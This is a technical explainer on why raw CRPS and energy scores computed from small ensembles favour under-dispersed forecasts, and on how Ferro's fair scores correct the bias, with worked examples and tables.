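# Scoring small ensembles: the finite-sample bias of the CRPS and the energy score, and how to correct it

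## How a forecast made of samples is scored

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well a probabilistic forecast of a single number, such as tomorrow's rainfall, agrees with the observed value. The energy score does the same for several numbers forecast together. Weather services and statisticians use both scores to rank forecasting systems, and machine-learning developers also train models to minimize them.

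Both scores take a probability distribution as their input, but many forecasting systems supply only an ensemble, which is a set of M separate forecasts, called members, for the same outcome. Calculating the scores from the members instead of a full distribution makes little difference when M is large, but when M is small, the usual calculation on average favours forecasts with too little spread.

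### Ensembles and their size

A weather service makes an ensemble by running its model several times from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly. In an example from the Met Office's *Understanding ensemble forecasting*, 6 of 24 runs, or members, have more than 5 mm of rain at some place, so the forecast chance of more than 5 mm there is 25%. Most people encounter ensembles as the "% chance of rain" in a phone app, according to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*. Outside meteorology, ensembles come from sources such as generative machine-learning models and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from complicated distributions, according to *Ensemble forecasts* in the scoringrules software guide.

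The members are a sample from a predictive distribution. A sample of 24 gives a rough estimate of that distribution, which infinitely many members would determine completely.

M stays low because every member needs a full run of the model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 members with perturbed starting conditions and one without, four times a day on a grid of about 9 km, as its *Medium Range Ensemble* describes. The number 50 dates from December 1996, according to Leutbecher's ECMWF slides, *Ensemble size* (2017). An article also titled *Ensemble size* explains that the computation needed grows in proportion to M, so a smaller ensemble frees resources for other improvements such as finer resolution.

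Research uses even fewer members. Scientists testing a change to a model must wait for every run, and Leutbecher's *How many ensemble members are desirable?* reports tests with as few as 2 to 8. Machine-learning methods that correct a weather model's output commonly train on around 10 members and then run on 50 or more, according to Roberts (2026), *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*.

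AI weather models have sharply reduced the computing needed for each ensemble member. The US weather agency NOAA has a 31-member AI ensemble that needs about 9% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart (NOAA, 2025). It has since combined the two into an operational ensemble of 62 members, described in NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. Even so, most ensembles scored today have between 2 and about 50 members.

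### The CRPS

The rain forecast gives a probability of 0.75 that rainfall stays at or below 5 mm. The outcome is recorded as 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, a standard score for yes-or-no events, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Here it is 0.06 if rainfall stays at or below 5 mm and 0.56 if it exceeds 5 mm.

The CRPS repeats this comparison at every possible threshold and adds up the results. Let F(x) be the forecast probability of a value at or below x, and let y be the observation. Then

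CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x has reached the observation and 0 before that. A low score is good, and the score has the units of the forecast quantity (millimetres, degrees).

The same number has a second form, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use to extend the score to vectors:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|.

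X and X' are two independent draws from the predictive distribution, and E is the average over all such draws. (Gneiting and Raftery first write the score with the opposite sign, so that higher scores are better.) The first term is the expected distance between a draw and the observation, and it grows as the forecast puts more probability far from the observation. The second term is half the mean pair distance, E|X − X'|, which measures the forecast's spread. This term is subtracted, so the spread of a wide forecast offsets part of the first term. A forecast of a single value has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error, and single-valued and probabilistic forecasts can be compared on the same scale.

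### The energy score

For a forecast of several quantities at once, Gneiting and Raftery keep the second form and replace the absolute differences by straight-line distances between vectors:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X'‖.

For a single quantity, the energy score equals the CRPS. The general definition also allows the distances to be raised to a power between 0 and 2, which most users set to 1.

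*STIPP* (2026), a study of weather forecasts over the French Alps, points out that the CRPS, computed separately for each quantity, does not measure how the quantities vary together. Scoring them jointly does. Suppose two neighbouring towns will both have 10 °C tomorrow. One forecast gives even odds to "both 10" and "both 20". Another gives even odds to "10 in the first, 20 in the second" and the reverse. Both forecasts give each town an even chance of 10 or 20, so the CRPS for each town is 2.5 either way. The energy score is 3.5 for the first forecast and 6.5 for the second, which gave no chance of the two towns having the same temperature.

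### Propriety

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution of the outcome, whatever that distribution is. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery show that the CRPS and the energy score are both strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean distance.

Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and chooses its standard deviation σ. The expected CRPS is then (√(2(1 + σ²)) − σ)/√π.

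| Forecast σ | Expected distance to the observation | Half the mean pair distance | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| 1 (the truth) | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.13 | 0.66 |

The lowest expected CRPS is at σ = 1, as propriety requires. The lowest value in the column of distances is at σ = 0, so scoring by the distance to the observation alone would favor a forecast of complete certainty about an uncertain outcome. Gneiting and Raftery give the similar case of the expected squared distance between forecast and observation as an example of an improper score, under which a forecaster does best to hide the uncertainty and quote a single value. The pair term makes the CRPS proper, and its size must be exactly right, because too small a credit for spread would move the best σ below 1 and too large a credit would move it above.

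### Members in place of the distribution

An ensemble has no formula for F, so the usual approach is to treat its M members as the whole forecast, each with probability 1/M. F(x) is then the share of members at or below x, a step function that rises by 1/M at each member. This is one reason the CRPS is so common for ensembles, since the main alternative, the logarithmic score, needs a probability density, which a step function does not have.

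The raw CRPS is the CRPS of this staircase. In the distance form, averages over the members take the place of the expectations:

raw CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The double sum runs over all M² ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. The raw energy score is the same expression with distances between vectors.

For an ensemble with members 1, 2 and 4 and an observation of 3, the ensemble's cumulative distribution function and the observation's step function are both 0 below 1 and both 1 above 4, so only thresholds between 1 and 4 contribute to the integral.

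| Thresholds | Share of members at or below | Observation's step | Squared difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 2 to 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 3 to 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 |

The total is 6/9, or 2/3. Calculating the score from distances gives the same answer. The members lie 2, 1 and 1 away from the observation, an average of 4/3. The three pairs of different members lie 1, 3 and 2 apart. The double sum counts each pair once in each order, so it equals 12, and dividing by 2M² = 18 gives 2/3. The raw CRPS is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3.

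The agreement is exact for any ensemble, so the raw CRPS scores the ensemble's empirical distribution function without error. Any problem with the score must come from the difference between that function and the predictive distribution from which the ensemble was drawn.

### Reliability and how to check it

An ensemble is reliable if its members and the observation behave like draws from the same distribution. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, express this as exchangeability, meaning that swapping the observation with any member would not change the statistics over many forecasts. An ensemble with less spread than reliability requires is under-dispersed, and one with more is over-dispersed.

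Forecasters use the rank histogram as a simple check on reliability. They sort the members from lowest to highest, note where the observation falls among them, and count the positions over many forecasts. With M members there are M + 1 possible positions. In the example above, the observation 3 takes the third of four. A reliable ensemble fills all positions equally often, so the histogram is flat. A U shape, with the observation too often below or above every member, usually points to under-dispersion, a dome to over-dispersion and a slope to bias. Small ensembles can be misleading, because the observation often falls outside the members' range even when the forecast is perfectly reliable. This happens half the time with three members (two positions out of four) and about 4% of the time with 50.

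The second check compares the spread of the members with the error of their mean. The two are not quite equal, even for a reliable ensemble. If the predictive distribution has variance σ², the observation scatters around the true mean with variance σ², and the mean of M independent members adds a sampling error of its own, with variance σ²/M. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore σ²(M + 1)/M. The spread–error ratio allows for this:

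spread–error ratio = √( ((M + 1)/M) × average ensemble variance ÷ average squared error of the ensemble mean ),

with the variance computed using the divisor M − 1. Roberts writes the factor as (M + 1)/(M − 1) because he computes the variance with the divisor M, and the two versions agree. A ratio of 1 is what a reliable ensemble should give, a ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion and one above 1 over-dispersion. Without the factor, a reliable ensemble of two members would show a ratio of 0.82 and look badly under-dispersed. At 50 members the factor changes the ratio by only 1%.

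A reliable ensemble passes both checks, but so do some unreliable ones. Dirkson and Buehner show that an ensemble can produce a flat histogram and a ratio of 1 even if its members vary too much or too little from one forecast occasion to another. The checks also don't measure how informative a forecast is. A forecast that repeats the local historical record every day is reliable by construction, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to cancel tomorrow's match. The CRPS combines reliability and informativeness in one number, which is much of its appeal for ranking systems.

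### The problem with few members

Suppose the members 1, 2 and 4 came from a model whose predictive distribution was exactly right. The raw CRPS would still compare the observation with a step function that has three steps, and another run of the same model would put the steps somewhere else. Propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score when the score is applied to the distribution itself. A model developer can change the distribution that the members come from, but the score is computed from only a few random draws from it, so propriety does not guarantee that the true distribution will get the best expected score.

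Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) show in *On the effect of ensemble size* that the expected raw CRPS of a forecasting system falls as the number of members M grows. This complicates comparisons between systems with different numbers of members. A worse problem is that the score can also rank distributions wrongly at a fixed M. The clearest case is M = 1, where the pair term is zero and only the distance to the observation remains. In the normal example, the best expected score then goes to σ = 0, although the true value is 1. With more members the pair term is no longer zero but is still too small, so the raw CRPS, in Roberts's words, "rewards overconfident forecasts".

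## Why the raw score prefers too little spread

The pair term of the raw CRPS is too small because its double sum includes each member's distance to itself, which is always zero. If the members are drawn independently from the same predictive distribution, the size of the shortfall can be found by counting pairs. Ferro (2014) says in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* that independence is often a good approximation for weather and climate ensembles, even when scientists choose the starting conditions systematically, because the models are chaotic.

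### The expected raw score

The first term of the raw CRPS is the average of the M distances between the ensemble members and the observation y. For a fixed y, each distance has the expected value E|X − y| over all the ensembles that the forecasting system could have produced, so the first term is right on average for any M.

Of the M² ordered pairs in the double sum, M have a distance of zero. The other M(M − 1) join two different members, and each has the expected distance E|X − X'|. Dividing the sum by 2M² gives

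expected pair term = ((M − 1)/M) × ½ E|X − X'|.

The raw score therefore gives a forecast only (M − 1)/M of the credit for spread that the CRPS would give its predictive distribution. This fraction is 50% for two members, 90% for ten and 98% for fifty. In the ensemble 1, 2, 4, for instance, different members lie 2 apart on average, but the average over all nine ordered pairs is 4/3, because three of those pairs match a member with itself and contribute zero.

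Since the score subtracts the pair term, the missing credit makes the score higher, which is worse:

expected raw CRPS = CRPS(F, y) + E|X − X'|/(2M).

Ferro and colleagues derived this excess in 2008 from the integral form of the score. The excess can also be explained by the mean pair distance, which requires two separate draws, X and X', while the raw score uses a single set of members for both. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for the same bias in the energy distance, which measures the difference between two distributions and contains the same kind of pair term.

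The same counting applies when the forecast is a vector, so the raw energy score has an excess of E‖X − X'‖/(2M). Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, work this out for traffic simulators that produce a different trajectory on every run. They warn that dividing by M² makes the calibration target depend on the number of runs, although it looks like a harmless way to take an average.

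The excess depends only on the ensemble size M and the mean pair distance, not on the observation. A narrower forecast has a smaller mean pair distance, and so a smaller excess. For a normal predictive distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean pair distance is 2σ/√π, so the excess is σ/(M√π). With σ = 1 this is 0.28 for two members, 0.056 for ten and 0.011 for fifty. By comparison, the expected CRPS of a perfect forecast with σ = 1 is 0.56.

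In a reliable ensemble the observation behaves like one more member, so E|X − y|, averaged over observations, equals E|X − X'|, and the expected CRPS is half that value. The excess in the raw score is then exactly 1/M of the expected CRPS, whatever the shape of the distribution. A reliable ten-member ensemble therefore has a raw score that is on average 10% higher than it would be with infinitely many members.

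### How the excess moves the optimum

The excess is proportional to spread, so a developer can reduce it by making the forecast narrower. If it were 0.056 for all ten-member ensembles, it would not affect the ranking of two ten-member systems.

Narrowing the forecast also moves the predictive distribution away from the truth, which raises its expected CRPS. Near the truth this increase is tiny, because the expected CRPS has its minimum there and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The excess, however, shrinks linearly as σ decreases, so narrowing the forecast slightly from the true spread always lowers the expected raw score.

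With ten members and a true standard deviation of 1, cutting σ from 1 to 0.9 raises the expected CRPS by 0.0015 and lowers the excess by 0.0056. Cutting σ again to 0.8 raises the expected CRPS by 0.0048 and lowers the excess by the same 0.0056. Cutting it to 0.7 raises the expected CRPS by 0.0086, which is more than the excess falls. The expected raw score is therefore lowest at a σ somewhat above 0.8.

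Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, call this displacement the "bias of the optimum", to distinguish it from a bias in the score's value. They study the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the observation. Because an ensemble has no density, they consider forecasters who fit a normal curve to the members and score the curve. The optimum is displaced there too, but toward too much spread. The members of a small ensemble sometimes lie close together by chance, which makes the fitted curve far too narrow, and an observation outside it then receives a very bad score. Widening the predictive distribution makes this rarer. From their formula for the expected score, the best σ for a true value of 1 is √((M − 1)/(M − 3)), which is 1.41 for five members and 1.06 for twenty.

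Whether a small sample favors too little or too much spread depends on how the score's excess changes with spread. For the CRPS and the energy score, the excess grows with spread, so they favor too little.

### A single threshold

The mechanism is easier to see for a yes-or-no event, such as more than 5 mm of rain. Ferro gives an example with one member and an event whose true probability is 1/4. One forecaster draws the member from the true distribution, so it predicts the event a quarter of the time. Another always issues a member that predicts no event. The Brier score is 0 when the member is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the expected score is the probability of being wrong. The first forecaster sometimes misses the event and sometimes predicts it when it doesn't happen, for an expected score of 3/16 + 3/16 = 3/8. The second is wrong only when the event happens, so it gets a better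 expected score of 1/4.

For M members, let Q be the true probability of the event and P the probability that any one member predicts it. The forecast probability is the share of members that predict the event, and its expected Brier score is

Q(1 − Q) + (P − Q)² + P(1 − P)/M.

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecast can reduce it. The second is the penalty for drawing members with the wrong probability. Together they make up the score that a forecaster would get by issuing P directly, and they are smallest at P = Q. The last part is the variance of the share around P, because a handful of members will rarely show exactly the probability behind them. This variance is largest at P = ½ and vanishes at 0 and 1, so it pulls the optimum away from the middle. Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

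P = (MQ − ½)/(M − 1),

with 0 or 1 in its place if the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1. The distance between the best P and the truth, before any such cut, is (Q − ½)/(M − 1). An event with even odds suffers no distortion, and for all others the best P lies closer to certainty than the true probability does.

For Q = 0.25 the formula reproduces the values that Ferro reports, 0, 0.17 and 0.21:

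| Members M | Best P | Expected score at best P | Expected score at P = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.229 | 0.234 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.210 | 0.211 |

With two members, the best policy is again never to predict an event that happens a quarter of the time. If each member predicts the event with the correct probability of 0.25, the forecast probability is 0 on 56% of occasions, 50% on 38% and 100% on the remaining 6%. The event happens a quarter of the time in all three cases, so the forecast probability is off by 0.25 on most occasions and by 0.75 on a few, whereas a forecast of zero is always off by 0.25. Ferro and colleagues make the general point that a finite ensemble is intrinsically unreliable even if its members come from exactly the right distribution, because its forecast probabilities scatter more widely than the true ones.

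The distortion is strongest for rare events. Suppose that ten members all predict no event, and one is then changed to predict it, raising the forecast probability from 0 to 10%. If the event does not happen, the score worsens from 0 to 0.01. If it does happen, the score improves from 1 to 0.81. For an event with true probability Q, the change breaks even on average when 0.19 × Q = 0.01 × (1 − Q), which gives Q = 5%. For M members the break-even probability is 1/(2M), which is 1% for fifty members. For any event rarer than this, an ensemble in which no member ever predicts the event gets the best expected score.

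### All thresholds together

The CRPS is the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds, so the same argument applies to a whole distribution. Let Q(u) be the true probability of a value at or below u, and P(u) the probability under the distribution the members are drawn from. Integrating the first two terms of the Brier formula over u gives the expected CRPS of that distribution. Integrating the third gives the excess, E|X − X'|/(2M), because the mean pair distance E|X − X'| equals 2∫P(u)(1 − P(u)) du. The excess is therefore the sampling variance of the ensemble's step function, integrated over all thresholds.

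At each threshold u, the best choice is P(u) = (MQ(u) − ½)/(M − 1), cut off at 0 and 1. P(u) never falls as Q(u) rises, so choosing the best value separately at each threshold still gives consistent probabilities. For example, the chance of staying below 5 mm is never higher than the chance of staying below 10 mm. One distribution is therefore best at all thresholds.

*Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions* (Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson, 2013) identifies the distribution that gives the best expected raw CRPS when an ensemble's M members are drawn from it independently. It is the true distribution with everything below its 1/(2M) quantile and above its 1 − 1/(2M) quantile removed, and the rest scaled up so that its total probability is 1. (A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies.) The cut removes a fraction 1/M of the probability, half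 from each tail.

Suppose that tomorrow's rainfall is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 40 mm. A two-member forecasting system gets the lowest expected raw CRPS by drawing its members from the middle half of that range, between 10 and 30 mm. For ten members the best range is 2 to 38 mm, and for fifty it is 0.4 to 39.6 mm. With a single member, the best forecast is always the median, 20 mm.

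Fricker and colleagues were concerned with climate predictions, which often have very few members. The decadal forecasts they used as an illustration had three, so the cut removes a sixth of the distribution at each end. Many users care most about outcomes such as exceptional heat, which lie in the parts that the best-scoring ensemble never samples. When M = 1, the best-scoring forecast is the median. If the uncertainty about the climate changes little from one forecast to the next, the median hardly changes either, so the best-scoring sequence of forecasts is almost constant. A sequence of random draws from the correct distribution would vary as much as the real climate but get a worse score.

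The truncation result applies to members drawn at random from a distribution. A forecaster who could choose each member individually would score even better by issuing particular quantiles, but that is a different use of an ensemble, and the score should be judged differently for it.

### How much spread is best for a normal distribution

Developers can rarely cut off the tails of a forecast at will, but they can often turn its spread up or down. The effect is easy to calculate in the normal example, where the true standard deviation is 1 and the members now come from a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation σ. The expected raw CRPS is

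√(2/π) × √(1 + σ²) − ((M − 1)/M) × σ/√π.

This is the expression for the full distribution, except for the factor (M − 1)/M on the credit for spread. The derivative is zero when √2 × σ/√(1 + σ²) = (M − 1)/M, which gives

best σ = (M − 1)/√(M² + 2M − 1).

The table lists the values for two or more members next to the standard deviation of the truncated distribution, which is the best possible sampling distribution. Ferro reports the first three values for the normal distribution.

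| Members M | Best σ for a normal forecast | Share cut from each tail | Standard deviation of the truncated truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 25% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 12.5% | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 6.25% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 2.5% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.5% | 0.96 |

For larger ensembles, the best-scoring spread falls short of the correct value of 1 by about 2/M. The rule 2/(M + 1) is closer, giving 0.18 for ten members against the exact 0.175. The best-scoring spread scales with the true standard deviation, so if tomorrow's temperature has a standard deviation of 3 °C given everything known today, a ten-member ensemble gets its best expected raw score with a spread of about 2.5 °C. Except at M = 2, the distortion is slightly smaller if the forecast must be normal, because a normal distribution keeps its tails and can only shrink as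 a whole.

With two members, the expected raw CRPS is 0.85 if the members come from the true distribution and 0.75 if they come from the narrower distribution with σ = 0.38, so the narrow forecast appears 12% better. The CRPS of the full distribution is 0.56 for the truth and 0.64 for the narrow forecast, which is 13% worse.

The best σ's advantage over the correct one, as a fraction of the score, shrinks roughly as 1/M², from 0.8% for ten members to 0.04% for fifty. Someone comparing two systems over a season may never notice a difference that small. But the best σ is still 4% too small at fifty members. A procedure that adjusts σ to minimize the average score over a very large number of cases would therefore still settle near the wrong value, which matters when the score is used as a training loss.

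### Several quantities forecast together

For normal forecasts with the right centre and shape, the distortion does not grow with the number of quantities in the forecast, even though typical distances between vectors do.

Let the outcome be a vector with a multivariate normal distribution. The forecast has the same mean and the same correlations, and all its standard deviations are σ times the true ones. The difference between a member and the outcome is then also normal, with the true shape and √(1 + σ²) times the true size. The difference between two members has the same shape and √2 × σ times the true size. If c is the expected length of a random vector with the true shape, centred on zero, the two expected distances are

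E‖X − Y‖ = c√(1 + σ²) and E‖X − X'‖ = c√2 × σ,

where Y is the outcome. Zhou and colleagues give the first of these for the case in which all components are independent and have equal variance. The expected raw energy score is therefore

c × [√(1 + σ²) − ((M − 1)/M) × σ/√2].

The number of quantities and their correlations affect only c, which multiplies the whole formula and so doesn't change which σ minimizes it. For one quantity, c is 0.80 and the formula reduces to the expected raw CRPS. For a hundred independent quantities with unit variance, c is about 10. In both cases the best σ is (M − 1)/√(M² + 2M − 1), which for a ten-member ensemble is 0.83 of the true spread.

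*Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion* (2026) gives an example of realistic size. Its models fill gaps in magnetic measurements by jointly predicting 60 numbers, five quantities in each of twelve time bins, with 39 members per forecast. The paper uses the corrected score. Under the raw score, a normal forecast of the right shape would have scored best with 0.95 times the true spread.

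The result assumes that only the scale can change. If the correlations can also change, some other distortion might improve the score more than equal shrinkage in every direction. The truncation result also does not extend directly to vectors, because it relies on thresholds along a single line.

The preference for too little spread is strongest, in any dimension, when the score leaves out the pair term altogether. According to Zhou and colleagues, researchers who calibrate random traffic simulators commonly run the simulator several times and average the distances between the simulated trajectories and the observed one. This treats each run as a one-member ensemble, and adding more runs only makes the average more precise. As with a single quantity, the expected error is lowest at σ = 0, so this method pushes the simulator's randomness towards zero, even if real drivers vary from one run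 to the next. Zhou and colleagues prove a similar collapse for squared errors without assuming a normal distribution, provided that the simulator can change its spread without changing its mean.

### Why propriety still holds

The raw CRPS can favor an ensemble with too little spread over one drawn from the true distribution, even though the CRPS is strictly proper. This is consistent with Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, which concerns the distribution being scored. For the raw CRPS, that is the ensemble's step function, not the distribution its members were drawn from. If a forecaster could issue the true distribution itself, no ensemble would beat it on average.

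In the derivations above, the developer chooses a distribution to draw from. Averaged over the draws, that distribution's score is the CRPS plus E|X − X'|/(2M). This sum is a new scoring rule for distributions, which the theorem does not cover, and the table of best σ shows that it is improper.

A narrower distribution can produce better step functions on average, and the raw CRPS correctly gives them better scores. The two steps of a two-member ensemble approximate a normal distribution only crudely, and draws from the true distribution often put one or both steps far out in the tails, where they represent the whole distribution badly. Members from a narrower distribution keep the steps closer to the middle. In the normal example with M = 2, the squared difference between the step function and the true distribution function, integrated over all thresholds, averages 0.28 when σ = 1 and 0.18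 when σ = 0.38. The better score does not mean that the narrower distribution itself is closer to the truth.

Siegert and colleagues make the same distinction between a forecast derived from an ensemble and the underlying distribution of its members. They treat propriety as a property of scores that take a distribution as input, so it makes no sense to ask whether a score that takes only a set of members is proper, and such scores need a separate criterion. That criterion cannot require random draws to be the best possible members, because for any score, a forecaster free to choose the members could calculate and issue the values with the best expected score. Ferro therefore takes the random sampling as given and calls a score fair if its expected value, averaged over both the members and the observation, is best when the two come from the same distribution. The raw CRPS and the raw energy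 score fail this criterion for every finite M.

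## Computing the fair score

The excess in the raw score comes from the M pairs that match a member with itself, so the remedy is to average the distances over the other M(M − 1) pairs only:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The self-pairs can stay in the double sum, since they add nothing to it. Only the divisor changes, from 2M² to 2M(M − 1). For the members 1, 2 and 4 and the observation 3, the average distance to the observation is still 4/3 and the double sum is still 12, but the divisor drops from 18 to 12. The score falls from 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 to 4/3 − 1 = 1/3.

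Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, show how the two scores are related for any single ensemble:

raw CRPS = fair CRPS + (1/M) × half the average distance between different members.

In the example, different members lie 2 apart on average, and the relation gives 2/3 = 1/3 + (1/3) × 1. The relation is an arithmetic identity, so it holds however the members were generated. If you have stored the raw score and the average distance between different members, you can compute the fair score without going back to the forecasts.

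### Why the correction works

Suppose that the members are independent draws from a predictive distribution F, and that there are at least two of them. The first term of the raw score was already right on average, and the fair score leaves it alone. The M(M − 1) ordered pairs of different members each have the expected distance E|X − X'|, so dividing their sum by 2M(M − 1) gives exactly ½ E|X − X'| on average. Therefore

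expected fair CRPS = CRPS(F, y)

for every observation and every M from 2 upwards.

If the observations also vary, with true distribution G, the expected fair CRPS equals the expected CRPS of F. Because the CRPS is strictly proper, this is lowest only when F = G. This expected score does not depend on the number of members, so Gneiting and Raftery's theorem applies to the distribution the members come from. In the normal example with two members, the fair score therefore ranks the correct spread ahead of the narrow forecast with σ = 0.38, which had the better raw score.

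The proof uses independence only for the pairs of members. If the members depend on one another, the average distance between them no longer estimates the mean pair distance and, as Roberts notes, the score is no longer fair.

A score is unbiased if its average equals the score of the full distribution, which is a stronger requirement than fairness. Twice the fair CRPS would still be fair, since it would be lowest on average for the true distribution, but its average would be double the CRPS of the full distribution. Zhou and colleagues point out that the fair score is unbiased for any one setting of a simulator's parameters, but the setting with the lowest score in a finite simulation is generally still off by an amount of order 1/M, because taking the minimum of noisy values is not linear.

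### Two members at a time

The fair CRPS is also an average over all pairs of different members, where each pair contributes

½ (|xᵢ − y| + |xⱼ − y| − |xᵢ − xⱼ|).

If the observation lies between the two members, its distances to them add up to the distance between them, and the pair contributes zero. If both members lie on the same side of the observation, the pair contributes the distance from the observation to the nearer one. The fair CRPS is therefore the distance from the observation to the interval between two members, averaged over all pairs. In the example, the observation 3 is at distance 1 from the interval from 1 to 2 and lies within the other two intervals, so the average is 1/3.

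No pair can contribute a negative amount, so the fair CRPS is never negative, even though it subtracts more than the raw score does. A two-member ensemble scores a perfect zero whenever its members lie on either side of the observation. If 20 mm is observed, for example, members of 19 and 21 mm and members of 0 and 40 mm both score zero.

Forecasters can't exploit this by placing two members far apart, because they control only the distribution from which the members are drawn. Two draws from a wide distribution often land on the same side of the observation and far from it. In the normal example, a correct two-member forecast contains the observation between its members a third of the time, and otherwise the nearer member misses by 0.85 on average. Doubling the spread raises the share of perfect scores to 44%, but the average miss grows to 1.16. The expected score worsens from 0.56 to 0.66,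 as it does for the full distributions.

With more members, the outermost ones can still move in some ways without changing the fair score. If the member at 4 moves to 40, the interval from 1 to 2 still misses the observation by 1 and the others still contain it, so the fair score stays at 1/3, while the raw score rises from 0.67 to 4.67. A single fair score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a single ensemble, and this insensitivity can cause problems when developers train a model on the score.

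### At a single threshold

For a yes-or-no event such as more than 5 mm of rain, let w be the number of members that turn out wrong. The raw Brier score is (w/M)². This is the chance of picking two wrong members in a row if the first goes back before the second pick. The fair Brier score is the chance of picking two wrong members without putting the first one back:

fair Brier score = w(w − 1)/(M(M − 1)).

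For an ensemble of four, the two scores are as follows.

| Wrong members | Raw Brier score | Fair Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the event has true probability Q and each member independently predicts it with probability P. For any two members, the probability that the event happens and both miss it is Q(1 − P)², and the probability that it does not happen and both predict it is (1 − Q)P². The expected fair score is the sum of these, Q(1 − Q) + (P − Q)², which is lowest at P = Q. It lacks the term P(1 − P)/M, which pulled the raw score's optimum towards certainty. For an event with a true probability of 0.25 and two members, the fair score averages 0.19 if each member predicts the event a quarter of the time and 0.25 if no member ever does. The raw score averages 0.28 and 0.25 in the same two cases.

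Integrating the fair Brier score over all thresholds gives the fair CRPS. A member is wrong at a threshold that lies between it and the observation. In the example, two members are wrong only for thresholds between 2 and 3. The fair Brier score is (2 × 1)/(3 × 2) = 1/3 over that interval, which has width 1, and zero everywhere else, so the fair CRPS is 1/3.

Zamo and Naveau also discuss an earlier remedy, by Müller and colleagues, which replaces the square in the integral with an absolute value. Each threshold then contributes w/M, and the integral is the average distance from the members to the observation, with no pair term. The best ensemble under that score has every member at the median.

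### Ferro's definition and theorem

By Ferro's criterion, a score is fair if its expected value is best when the members' distribution p equals the observation's distribution q, whatever q is. It is strictly fair if no other p does equally well. Equivalently, a score is fair if averaging it over the random draws of the members gives a proper score for p.

His theorem says which scores for yes-or-no events are fair. Write s(i, 1) for the score when i of the M members predict the event and it happens, and s(i, 0) for the score when it does not, with low scores being good. The score is fair if, for every i from 0 to M,

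(M − i) × [s(i + 1, 0) − s(i, 0)] = i × [s(i − 1, 1) − s(i, 1)],

and if s(i, 0) never falls as i rises. The bracket on the left is the cost of one more false alarm, and its weight is the number of members that could switch from no to yes. The bracket on the right is the cost of one fewer correct warning, and its weight is the number of members that could switch from yes to no.

To prove it, Ferro takes the slope of the expected score with respect to p at p = q. The slope is the sum over i of the differences between the two sides of the equation, each weighted by the binomial probability of i predictions. Such a sum can be zero for every q only if every difference is zero, so a score that breaks the equation for any i cannot be fair. The condition that s(i, 0) never falls then makes p = q a minimum.

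For i = 0 the equation reduces to s(1, 0) = s(0, 0), so a false alarm by a single member must receive no penalty. Any penalty would again make it best never to predict a sufficiently rare event. For i = M the equation likewise requires no penalty when a single member misses the event. The raw Brier score penalizes both cases by 1/M². The fair Brier score satisfies the equation for every i, with both sides equal to 2i(M − i)/(M(M − 1)).

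For some ensemble sizes, the fair Brier score is one of many fair scores. Ferro considers scores that treat events and non-events alike and run from 0, when every member is right, to 1, when every member is wrong. With two or three members, exactly one such score is fair. With four, a fair score can give an evenly split ensemble any value from 0 to 1/4, and that value determines the other scores. The fair Brier score gives this ensemble 1/6 and is also unbiased.

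The fair score also extends to a continuous quantity such as rainfall. Each threshold turns the members and the observation into yes-or-no outcomes, and a fair score for these is best on average when P equals Q. The true distribution achieves this at every threshold, so the integral over thresholds is fair too. Ferro allows the integral to give some thresholds more weight than others, so a user who cares mainly about heavy rain can emphasize it and keep the score fair. The scoringrules guide gives the corresponding formula.

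### Why one member is not enough

For M = 1 the formula divides zero by zero, and no other formula gives a useful fair score. Suppose that an event has probability Q and a forecaster issues a single yes or no. A random draw that is "yes" with probability Q gets a weighted average of the two answers' expected scores. If one answer has a better expected score, always giving it beats the draw. The draw can be optimal for every Q only if both answers always score the same, which makes the score independent of the forecast.

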